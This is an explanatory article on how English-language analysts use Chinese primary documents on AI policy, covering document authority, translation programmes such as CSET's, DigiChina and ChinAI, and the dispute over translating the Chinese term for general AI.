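# Chinese-language primary sources in AI policy analysis and CSET's translations

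## What counts as a primary document on Chinese AI policy

A primary document on Chinese AI policy is a text that comes from the actor under study. It may be a Party decision, a government plan, a regulation, a technical standard, a speech, or a readout, which is the official published summary of a closed meeting. Analysts writing in English have a working norm of reading the text in Chinese, or in a full translation, before stating what China has decided. A claim taken from a news report, a briefing or another analyst without checking the text is secondhand.

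Most people who make or influence AI policy in English do not read Chinese, so secondhand claims pass easily from one report to the next. For example, in July 2018 the US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson said in a speech that China had spent about $12 billion on "artificial intelligence systems" in 2017 and that the figure would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not specify that the money came from the government or was for research, and her method is not public. A year later an opinion piece in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development, as though both figures measured the same kind of spending.

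Acharya and Arnold, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traced that history in an endnote to *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019). Using the Chinese finance ministry's 2018 expenditure report, state grant data and official funding calls, they estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research and development came to a few billion dollars that year, about the same order of magnitude as planned American spending. They had only low to moderate confidence in the estimate, but were more confident that the true figure was not tens of billions a year. Their findings undercut the commentators who had treated Jamieson's number as a measure of state-funded research, but do not refute Jamieson herself, whose number covered something broader.

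Checking is harder without a translation, and even major documents can lack a full one. Matt Sheehan's 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, tabulated the most significant Chinese documents on AI governance and linked to an English translation wherever he had one. The only two without a full translation carried the name of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the highest-ranking issuer in the table. More recently, zh-ai-community's online index, *China AI Policy*, has gathered 40 official documents from 2017 to October 2026, with a plain-English summary for any that lacks a translation. These summaries help readers find documents, but a claim based only on a summary is still secondhand.

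### Kinds of document, in order of authority

In China, a document's political authority is separate from its legal force, and a reader has to keep track of both. The legal ranking is simpler. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), laws rank highest, and only the Congress (the national legislature) and its Standing Committee can pass them. Below laws are the administrative regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, followed by local regulations and the rules of ministries and local governments. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains how a procedure called "recording and review" enforces this ranking. Party decisions, government plans and the policy papers known as "opinions" are outside it. An official who ignores a plan from high enough up still runs a career risk, even though nobody can sue a company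 for missing a target in it.

The highest-ranking documents politically are decisions of the Party's Central Committee and readouts from its Politburo, the small group of leaders who run the Party between the Committee's meetings. Central Committee decisions bind Party bodies, and they bind ministries and provinces through the Party members who head them. One such decision reorganised the central bureaucracy in 2018. The *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies*, which sets out that reorganisation and which CSET has translated in full, opens with a request that all regions and ministries implement it conscientiously "in light of actual conditions", a phrase that leaves them some discretion.

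A Politburo readout is less directive, since it reports what the leaders discussed and stressed and usually assigns no task to a named office. CSIS, a Washington think tank, publishes some of them in translation. Both kinds of text outrank a remark by any one leader. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012), the system treats individual leaders' statements as less authoritative than committee-approved documents. That analysis dates from just before Xi Jinping took over the Party, so it needs some caution now.

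Party texts matter for AI policy even when they mention AI in passing. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule-of-law-based society", which Sheehan identifies as the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed about a year later, and rules on deepfakes about two years later.

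State Council plans and opinions come next. According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, the State Council coordinates 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments and is one step below the Politburo. In August 2025, the State Council published its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which set a target of 70 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. ChinaTalk considers these numbers more symbolic than rigorous because they have no objective metric. It also expects provincial officials to study the wording closely and design programmes to match. Such texts usually take effect by directing the bureaucracy, and later affect companies through subsidies, procurement and local schemes.

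Most of the AI-specific duties that fall directly on companies come from one level further down, in ministry regulations. The main issuer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, often jointly with other ministries. Its 2022 provisions require companies to file recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require lawful training data and, for services that could have the same effects, a security assessment. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes the generative AI measures as binding, says seven national authorities issued them, and notes that they cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not internal research and use. Drafts that ministries circulate for comment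 are not binding.

China has no general AI statute above these rules. The State Council has had one in its legislative plan since 2023, but the legislature had not passed it as of this autumn, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

National standards and technical documents look more like engineering than politics, but the same agencies steer them. Four central bodies, including the CAC, signed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which plans the standards for the whole AI industry. Chinese national standards are either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T, so the prefix is the first thing to check. Other technical papers are only advisory. One is version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2026 by TC260,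 the cybersecurity standards committee that the CAC oversees. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it identifies categories of risk and recommends measures against them.

Local governments issue regulations, rules and implementation schemes that apply only in their own territory. These documents are often more concrete than the corresponding national text, with named offices and budgets, but they are poor evidence of what other provinces do.

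Documents below this level are not binding. They include reports and white papers by state think tanks, some of which are close to the regulators. Sheehan says that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under the industry ministry, and a Tsinghua University institute contribute ideas to the rules.

Expert drafts are proposed laws that scholars write on their own initiative, and in English they are easily mistaken for government bills. Two groups of Chinese scholars have published drafts of an AI law. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) otherwise limited its government sources to official national documents, but it included both drafts because they might influence national policy. That seems reasonable, since Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the groups, also helped draft the State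 Council's 2025 opinions, according to ChinaTalk.

Company statements and press commentary rank last, but they can also give early signs of policy. *Promising Topics* includes company papers and warns that they do not fully represent national policy, though it notes that firms sit on standards bodies and join policy discussions. Tencent, for example, popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and regulators then used it in the title of their 2022 rules. Sheehan also traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" through state media to a 2017 Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps, four years before the regulation of that name. Such links are much easier to see afterwards, because the same newspapers also publish plenty of commentary that never leads to regulation.

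### The 2017 AI plan

The Chinese AI document that English-language writers know best is probably the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (hereafter the 2017 AI plan). The State Council completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It has three target dates, which appear as follows in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

| Date | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
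| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

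The plan also has a timetable for rules: first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial body of AI laws and regulations by 2025, and a more comprehensive one by 2030.

The 2017 AI development plan has the rank of a State Council plan, so its instructions go to officials. Its covering notice is addressed to every provincial government, every ministry and every institution directly under the State Council, and tells them to "please carefully implement" the plan. The notice appears in the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), and in an English version from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). DigiChina's translation omits the notice, so someone who reads only that version won't see the list of addressees.

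The last chapter, on implementation, requires officials to break the plan into tasks, name the unit responsible for each, draw up schedules and yearly plans, and assess progress annually and at the midpoint. Departments and local governments are to run trials, and the central government is to spread whatever can be replicated. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology handles the daily work.

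Lower levels of government responded with their own documents. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents the industry ministry's three-year action plan as one of several texts that add detail to the State Council's plan, with concrete metrics up to 2020. The education ministry wrote a plan for universities "specifically to implement" the 2017 AI plan, in the words of CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, and sent it to the provincial education departments. In June 2020 the Chongqing Municipal Government issued *重庆市建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区实施方案* (2020), a plan for a pilot zone that the city presented as a major step in carrying out the national plan. The covering notice went to Chongqing's districts and counties and ended with the same seven characters that the State Council had used in 2017, 请认真贯彻执行. Tracing what the national plan led to requires reading documents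 like these, many of which exist only in Chinese.

### Why an official English version is not enough

Some Chinese documents come with an official English text, but it may not be a reliable substitute for the original. Corey Lee Bell (2022), of the University of Technology Sydney, reviewed several controversies over Chinese diplomatic statements and concluded that the foreign ministry's translations vary in quality and sometimes convey a different message from the Chinese, perhaps intentionally in some cases.

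The political scientist Sabine Mokry measured the problem. Mokry, in *What's Lost in Translation?*, summarises her 2022 research note for the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis*. She took 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019, selected the passages on China's world view, its foreign policy goals and its means, and compared them with the official English. She sorted the differences into three grades:

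- Minor differences leave the meaning alone. The Chinese has "international situation" and the English has "world".
- Differences in degree convey the same idea more or less strongly. "Push forward the establishment of" a community of shared future becomes simply "build" one.
- Substantive differences change the meaning. One policy paper places the United Nations at the core of the "current" global governance system, and the English drops "current", and with it any hint that the system might change.

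More than half of the 91 documents differed in some way between their Chinese and English versions, and almost half contained at least one difference of degree or substance. In 70 percent of the substantive cases, the Chinese version signalled more ambition at odds with existing international norms than the English did. In the Chinese version of the 2017 report to the Party's 19th Congress, for example, the government intends to accelerate the transformation of the global governance system, whereas in the English it has merely encouraged that system's evolution.

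Every Party Congress report had differences between the Chinese and the official English, while most of the domestic speeches by the Party's general secretary and by foreign ministers had none. Mokry calls the Congress reports the most authoritative documents in the Chinese system, so the official English was least reliable for the texts that carried the most weight. She studied foreign policy, and her percentages may not apply to AI documents, which mostly address a domestic audience. She also left open the motives behind the differences. Her advice to compare the two versions before any close analysis still applies.

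That comparison no longer requires fluent Chinese. Mokry ran the originals through Google Translate and DeepL. Both tools revealed every difference of degree, and Google Translate revealed about 95 percent of the substantive differences and DeepL about 97 percent. Both missed a case in which the original Chinese used "great power" (大国) for China and the official English used only "a country".

### The American service that once filled the gap

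The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a branch of the CIA, translated foreign news reports, speeches and official documents into English. From 1974 the public could read a broad selection, updated daily. The service became the Open Source Center in 2004. Public access, which by then required a paid subscription, ended on 31 December 2013, as the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014) reported the following month. The center continued translating, but only for government readers.

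A CIA spokesman gave two reasons: the feed had become outdated and too costly to modernise, and individuals could now find foreign sources and machine translation online. Mokry's test partly supports the second reason, but only for a reader who already has the right text open. Machine translation does not help a reader who does not know that the text exists, or who cannot tell a Central Committee decision from a professor's proposal. Tanner Greer and Matt Ellison, who had just founded a translation centre, argued in The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers* that analysts need help judging a document's authority and decoding its slogans as much as they need the English words.

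Members of Congress have tried to restore a public translation service. In April 2024 the Office of Congressman Castro (2024) announced a bipartisan bill for a federally funded centre that would publish translations from China, Russia and other countries. At the time, the only well-funded American organisations doing this work were inside the intelligence agencies, according to the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research*. The bill never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Open Translation Center Act* (2024).

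## The case for translating whole documents: CSET, DigiChina and ChinAI

When the Open Source Center closed to outside readers, no public service took over its job. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, wrote that there was no single good source of open information on China, and that researchers needed an "air traffic controller" to direct them to the best sources. Much of the public translation on AI policy now comes from three small projects: CSET's translation programme, DigiChina at Stanford University, and ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

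### The language asymmetry

Ding has made the best-known argument for this work. In a 2019 article for the news site TechNode, Ding wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big developments in Western AI within a day or two, such as a DeepMind breakthrough or an op-ed by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Most Chinese researchers can read English, but "the reverse is not true", as Ding put it in a piece that The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) summarised. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) notes that Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had made the same observation years before.

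In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes the project as a bet that the best-informed people on many questions about China and AI are Chinese and share what they know in Chinese. One example from 2018 is an essay by Li Guofei, a writer whom Chinese investors respect. In English-language headlines that year, China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Li interviewed insiders at Tencent, one of those giants, and reported that its departments treated customer data as their private property, which left the company's algorithms with only a rough picture of each user. He also reported that very few Tencent engineers worked solely on improving the algorithms.

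Ding concluded from sources like these that Western observers consistently overrate Chinese AI. That conclusion has held up poorly. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, DigiChina editor Graham Webster described the models then coming out of Chinese labs as very powerful. Chinese sources are still worth reading, because they cover progress as well as problems, but an insider's account of a company today is weak evidence of where the company will be in two years.

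The 2017 AI plan best shows the case for translating whole documents and not just the striking passages. In it, the State Council wrote that China still lagged behind developed countries. It listed a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things, and said that the supply of top AI talent fell far short of demand. Yet many Western observers assumed from the plan that China already led the field, according to Ding in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. DigiChina's full translation includes the State Council's assessment, but someone who knew only the 2030 target would have missed it. Readers also need the whole text to establish that a document leaves a subject out.

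Documents matter more as researchers lose other ways of learning about China. Tanner Greer, whose Center for Strategic Translation also publishes annotated Chinese texts, told City Journal's *Parsing China* that outsiders can't get into most Chinese archives, that officials no longer give interviews and that even visas are hard to get.

### How CSET makes a translation

CSET was publishing translations by the autumn of 2019. An early one was a government notice with guidelines for companies building "open innovation platforms" for AI. The reasoning behind the programme is similar to that of a CSET memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*. They pointed out that the United States accounted for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development in 1960 but less than one-third by the time they wrote, and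 argued that American policymakers therefore needed timely collection and analysis of what other countries published.

Ben Murphy manages CSET's translations. He came to CSET after 14 years at the CIA, where his jobs included linguist, editor and translation manager, according to his CSET staff profile, *Ben Murphy*. Some translations come from CSET's own research. In 2018 the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on imports. CSET's report *Chokepoints*, published in May 2022, made the articles available in English for the first time. People outside CSET can also request a translation of a particular document through a form on its website.

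The published version of the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" opinions, CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), shows what a reader gets. The first page has these fields:

- **Summary.** CSET describes the policy in three sentences and draws attention to its support for open-source AI. The summary is CSET's reading and not part of the policy.
- **Title.** It appears in English and Chinese, which makes the original easy to search for.
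- **Author.** A note explains what the State Council is, which someone new to the subject needs in order to judge the document's rank.
- **Source.** CSET names the government website and gives two dates, 21 August for the text's completion and 26 August for its release. It links to the Chinese page and to an archived copy, which remains available if the government moves or deletes the page.
- **Translation date, translator and editor.** An outside company, Etcetera Language Group, did the translation and Murphy edited it. The date is 24 September 2025, 29 days after the release.

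The translation that follows includes the document number and the line addressing the document to provincial governments and ministries. Some English terms have the Chinese in brackets after them, and footnotes explain phrases that would be unclear if translated literally. One such phrase is "East-West Compute Transfer" (东数西算), a programme to build computing power in western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, to support data centres on the crowded east coast.

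Murphy also maintains a public glossary, the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*. It gives an English translation for each Chinese term, often with alternatives, an explanatory note and the date of the last change. He updated some entries as recently as March 2026. Several entries carry a warning that the English is tentative, usually because a Chinese company or product has no official English name.

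Publishing the full translation beside its source lets readers catch mistakes. In November 2020 CSET corrected a line in its translation of a Xi Jinping speech after readers objected. The blog Moon of Alabama (2021) reproduced the correction note. In the corrected version, Xi wants China to be able to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. This differs from planning to cut off theirs, and a reader with only a paraphrase could not have checked which one Xi meant. *Translation Matters*, an essay on the CSIS website, also argues that experts should routinely consult one another on how to translate key phrases.

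### How long readers wait

CSET groups related translations in short posts called Translation Snapshots, each with a paragraph on every document and a link to the full text. In a snapshot dated 19 December 2025, CSET (2025) covered five documents on Chinese standards for AI, most of them about the safety and security of generative AI. The post gives the dates of publication and translation, from which the delays follow:

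| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI services, technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 days |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI services, draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 days |
| Guidelines for the AI industry's standards system | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 456 days |
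| Security rules for data annotation, draft national standard | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 573 days |
| Security rules for training data, draft national standard | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 583 days |

The median delay is 456 days, or about 15 months, but five documents are too few to characterise the whole programme. Seven white papers on the AI industry listed in an earlier snapshot (CSET, 2023) had a median delay of 71 days. The longest of those delays was 839 days, for a paper from January 2018, before the programme existed. CSET seems able to translate prominent documents quickly, as it did with the "AI+" opinions, and seems to leave technical material for later.

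The delay mainly affects people who follow the details of regulation. China finalised its rules on data annotation and training data in April 2025, about six months before CSET published English versions of the drafts. For more than a year and a half, an analyst who couldn't read Chinese and wanted to know what the draft training-data rules required had to rely on machine translation, someone else's translation if one existed, or a secondhand summary.

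Chinese secrecy is part of the problem. When CSET published the snapshot, it had not seen a public full-text copy of either final standard, and it complained that China's standards body often held back new texts for months. But China made the final version of the basic security requirements public two months after completing it in April 2025, and CSET was still translating it in December.

### DigiChina

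DigiChina began in 2017 as a network of specialists at different institutions. Hendrix quotes its stated aim of understanding Chinese technology policy "through direct engagement with primary sources". Early on, the network mostly translated new laws and policies and explained them to English-speaking readers.

DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan came out on 1 August 2017, 12 days after the State Council released the original. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, Elsa Kania, and Webster, who was then at Yale Law School. They published their own analysis alongside it, took responsibility for any errors and asked readers for comments. The English is rough in places. For example, brain-inspired AI "awaits action", where the Chinese idiom (蓄势待发) describes something that has gathered strength and is about to take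 off. But the plan was long and people all over the world wanted to read it at once, so publishing a rough translation quickly was probably more useful than spending months polishing it.

DigiChina also runs forums in which several specialists each write a short interpretation of the same text, so readers can see where they disagree. A 2023 forum covered one of the expert drafts of an AI law, and another in 2025 covered Xi's remarks on AI to the Politburo that April.

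In the August 2025 interview, Webster said that translation had become "a little less important" to DigiChina in recent years, but he did not say why. He said DigiChina still produced periodic reports on subjects such as cross-border data flows. He was still using primary sources himself, and spent much of the interview working through the text of China's new Global AI Governance Action Plan. But he warned Hendrix that anyone who read only that plan would miss the nuance of positions that Chinese diplomats had been repeating for 15 years. A report can supply the background that a translation alone leaves out.

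### ChinAI

Ding started ChinAI in 2018 while at Oxford and had published 48 issues by April 2019. A typical issue introduces one Chinese article, translates a few key passages, links to the full translation in an open Google Doc, and ends with recommendations for further reading. Paid subscriptions are voluntary, and everyone receives the same content. Ding, who now teaches at George Washington University, calls the newsletter "(sometimes) weekly", though the archive shows an issue every week in April and May 2026. It had reached issue 365 by that summer.

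ChinAI differs from the other two projects mainly in what it translates. Ding includes government documents and think-tank reports, but a large share of the newsletter comes from technology media, company watchers and bloggers. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* describes the purpose as learning about China by reading what smart Chinese people are reading and writing. Each "Around the Horn" issue previews ten articles. *Around the Horn (26th episode)* includes one from a Tianjin media platform about automated traffic overtaking human traffic on the web, and what that means for China's closed-off "super apps".

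Such writing is good evidence of what Chinese engineers, investors and critics think, and it often describes how companies behave, but it can't establish what the state has decided. Ding also picks the articles that interest him, so the mix of subjects in ChinAI is a poor guide to the mix in China.

### Other translators

CSIS is more explicit about how it selects texts for its translation project, Interpret: China. It considers the author's standing, how widely others cite the text, and whether the text repeats the official line or makes a new argument that might influence policy. CSIS's *Interpret* dates the project to February 2022, and *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears* (Moriyasu, 2023) reported that it had 200 translations of speeches, academic papers and government documents a year later. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety,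 covers a narrower field in its reports and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. These are mostly analysis, but they lead readers to many of the Chinese documents on the subject. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute translates mainly military writing in its series "In Their Own Words", which also includes political texts such as Xi's *Speech at the General Assembly Commemorating the 110th Anniversary of the Revolution*.

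### Whether machine translation makes this unnecessary

Anyone can now use a language model to read a Chinese regulation in English within a minute. Compared with a wait of 456 days, that speed is a serious objection to these translation projects. Mokry's comparison of official Chinese texts with their English versions strengthens the objection, because older tools revealed nearly every important difference.

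The best-known reply from the translators' side is ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, an early 2024 issue of Ding's newsletter. It features an essay by a professional translator who tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence from an academic abstract. In the English, there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly than others. In academic English, this phrase means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but both tools produced Chinese meaning that such evidence existed, within some limits. That came close to reversing the point, and errors like this are hard to spot because the translation reads fluently.

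That test used one sentence, translated out of English by tools that are now nearly three years old, and Mokry's test is older. Language models have improved greatly since then, and neither test shows how often a current one would mistranslate a Chinese plan or technical standard. On this evidence, the case for human translators can't rest on machines being inaccurate.

Reproducibility is a better argument for published translations. GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism* argues that AI translation has become more fluent at the expense of fidelity, and that its output can vary from one run to the next. Two analysts may therefore quote different English for the same clause without realising it. A published translation gives them the same text to argue over, and a named editor who can correct it. An analyst who relies on a language model can partly solve this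 problem by publishing the output beside the Chinese, but few readers will be able to check the translation.

Readers still have to find the right text before a machine can translate it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that publishes data tools, built Scout to help them find it. The observatory's *Introducing Scout* explains that the volume of Chinese writing on technology overwhelms even professional analysts, that most foreigners have never heard of many of the leading outlets, and that people who don't read Chinese struggle to skim it even with the latest translation tools. Scout collects articles from selected Chinese sources, tags and summarises them in English, and links each one to the original and a machine translation.

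CSET uses machines to find documents, but people still translate and edit the ones it publishes in full. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for Scout recommends that users cite the original article in published work rather than Scout's summary, because machine translation or summarising may have introduced errors.

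## Disputes over what Chinese terms mean

Even in a full translation, translators have to choose one English term where the Chinese could support several. The most disputed example in AI policy is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which translators render as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general AI" or "general-purpose AI". AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, while general-purpose AI only has to handle many kinds of task, as ChatGPT already did in 2023. Readers who see "AGI" in a Chinese plan may therefore conclude that the leadership wants to build a human-level machine, when they might have seen only support for better chatbots if the same sentence had said "general-purpose AI".

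### Two readings of one term

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, hold that "AGI" and its Chinese counterpart mean the same thing. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they traced both terms to the same circle of researchers. Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang added that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

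The history is useful, but officials can use a term differently from the researcher who coined it. Hannas and Chang have also changed their reading. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and equated the term with a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out less capable than humans, comparable to them or better. They also praised the Chinese word order for avoiding the link with human intelligence that they disliked in "AGI". By January 2025, in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), they were defining general AI as a state in which computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. Chinese usage may have shifted after ChatGPT, which would justify the change, but their 2022 reading is close to the one their critics now defend.

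In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which uses the AGI reading to support a much larger claim. It argues that the Party has turned AGI from an implicit aim into a top-priority project, with frontier research and wide deployment as two parts of one strategy.

Kyle Chan (2026) took the opposite view in *Does China care about AGI?*, an issue of his newsletter High Capacity, arguing that in the few official texts that use it, the Chinese term means something closer to general-purpose AI. Company leaders speak of AGI differently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and a step towards superintelligence.

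In the Chinese that Chan quotes, Liang and Wu both used the Latin letters "AGI", but speakers don't always switch to English for the stronger meaning. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* found that for Chinese AI hobbyists the acronym mostly evokes Western technology and quick money. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, even people within the same Chinese company often lack a shared definition.

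### The April 2023 Politburo readout

The main official evidence is one sentence in the readout of a Politburo meeting on 28 April 2023. The leaders said China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, identified the readout as the first from the Politburo to promote 通用人工智能.

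English versions differed from the start. Heide translated the term as "general artificial intelligence" and explained in a footnote that the right English depends on context. Jiang and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, wrote that the Politburo told China to "pay attention to the development of AGI", which they described as a more powerful version of current AI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* used "general artificial intelligence" in its translation of the passage but "AGI" in its headline.

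Later that year the Party newspaper People's Daily ran an article explaining the term, and Chan quotes the key passage in both languages. The article contrasted specialised AI (专用人工智能), which uses a particular set of algorithms for particular tasks, with general AI, which can take in and combine text, images and speech, and apply what it has learned to a new task. This contrast is Chan's best evidence, because a system that does many things is the natural opposite of one that does a single thing. ChinaTalk made the same argument in a staged debate in early 2025, and added that the newspaper had described general AI as still in its early stages.

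The same passage also supports Hannas and Chang. People's Daily gave "strong AI" (强人工智能) as another name for general AI, and wrote that it can generalise as people do. Its idioms, 举一反三 and 触类旁通, describe a good student who learns one thing and works out the rest. "Strong AI" is an old name for human-like machine intelligence, and few people would use it for a versatile office tool. According to Heide, another state newspaper, Economic Daily, defined the term by universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. A general-purpose product doesn't need autonomy or creativity.

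These explanations are therefore more ambitious than "general-purpose AI" suggests. But they give no date, and neither definition requires a system to outperform people at most work. Many American readers associate "AGI" with both a date and that level of performance.

### The term in other official documents

The term "AGI" rarely appears in China's most important plans, though it ought to appear often if AGI were a central aim of Chinese policy. The table combines Chan's reading of the documents with checks by Helen Toner of CSET, who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's 2025 remarks, and the writer Johanna Costigan, who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new five-year plan.

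| Document | Term used? | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 AI plan | Once | Mathematical models and theory |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Yes | Leaders attach importance to its development |
| Readout of Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 | No | Self-reliance, applications and risks |
| "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | No | Adoption of AI across the economy |
| Government work report, March 2026 | No | "AI+" and open-source models |
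| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Once | "Explore" paths for its development |

The phrase in the 2017 AI plan, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theory", names one research topic among many. That can't support the claim in CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* that the plan had announced China's intent to create AGI and had named general AI as a key to dominating the field. The study offers better evidence in its collection of 850 papers by scientists affiliated with Chinese institutions, on subjects its researchers considered precursors of AGI, such as reasoning, memory and brain-inspired AI. The collection shows that many people do such research, but not how much priority it has within Chinese AI, because the researchers chose papers for relevance and set aside thousands on routine applications.

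Jamestown made the opposite mistake about the same plan. It wrote that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the Chinese term, although the article had earlier quoted the phrase containing it. This contradiction weakens its account of a steady move from an unnamed ambition to a named one.

Jamestown's reading of the Chinese State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) is weaker still. Jamestown concluded that the State Council had "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation, but the passages it quoted, on scientific foundation models, "AI-native enterprises" and AI agents as a service, do not contain the term. The document's numerical targets are adoption rates for devices and agents, and its 2035 goal is an "intelligent economy and smart society". Jamestown also cited an industry ministry meeting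 that called for coordinating 通用大模型 with 行业专用大模型. The second phrase means "industry-specific large models", so the 通用 in the first clearly means "general-purpose".

Jamestown's argument is stronger on local policy. Beijing's 2023 measures support embodied and brain-inspired research as new paths to general AI. The city also helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Chan thinks the measures hardly differ from ordinary AI policy, which is fair for their sections on data and computing power but understates how much their research agenda differs. If Beijing only wanted better chatbots, it would have little reason to fund several alternatives to the method behind them.

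The five-year plan is harder to judge. Its single relevant clause is 探索通用人工智能发展路径. In the DigiChina forum, Costigan read it as exploring pathways "toward general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society, read it as exploring the development of artificial general intelligence. The Chinese has no separate word for "toward", and a literal translation is "explore general AI development paths". If Costigan's "toward" is right, it weakens her "general-purpose", because governments don't usually look for a path to something they already have, and millions of Chinese people were already using general-purpose models by March 2026. But the clause can also mean finding the best way to develop an existing technology, and "explore" is a cautious verb. Costigan pointed out that the term appears in the five-year plan but not in that year's work report, which suggests a distant aim.

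An exchange on the forum LessWrong, titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, shows how much the reading of a clause can depend on its English translation. The poster treated the clause as a declaration about AGI. A commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was arguably a better translation. The poster accepted this but reasonably objected that a five-year plan sets top-level priorities, which often affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so it may commit resources that the 2017 plan did not. The commenter then agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and might refer to something like AGI. Both ended less certain than they began, which seems right. As for promotions, the instruction to "explore" has no target attached, so it gives a provincial leader's superiors little to measure.

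CSET's own translators don't follow Hannas and Chang. In January 2025 the centre published *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an English version of an interview with Zhu, the founder of the Beijing institute. The translator uses "general purpose AI" and explains in a note that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI by the original term, while "AGI" implies something that resembles human cognition. The translator also refers readers to Hannas and Chang's 2022 report.

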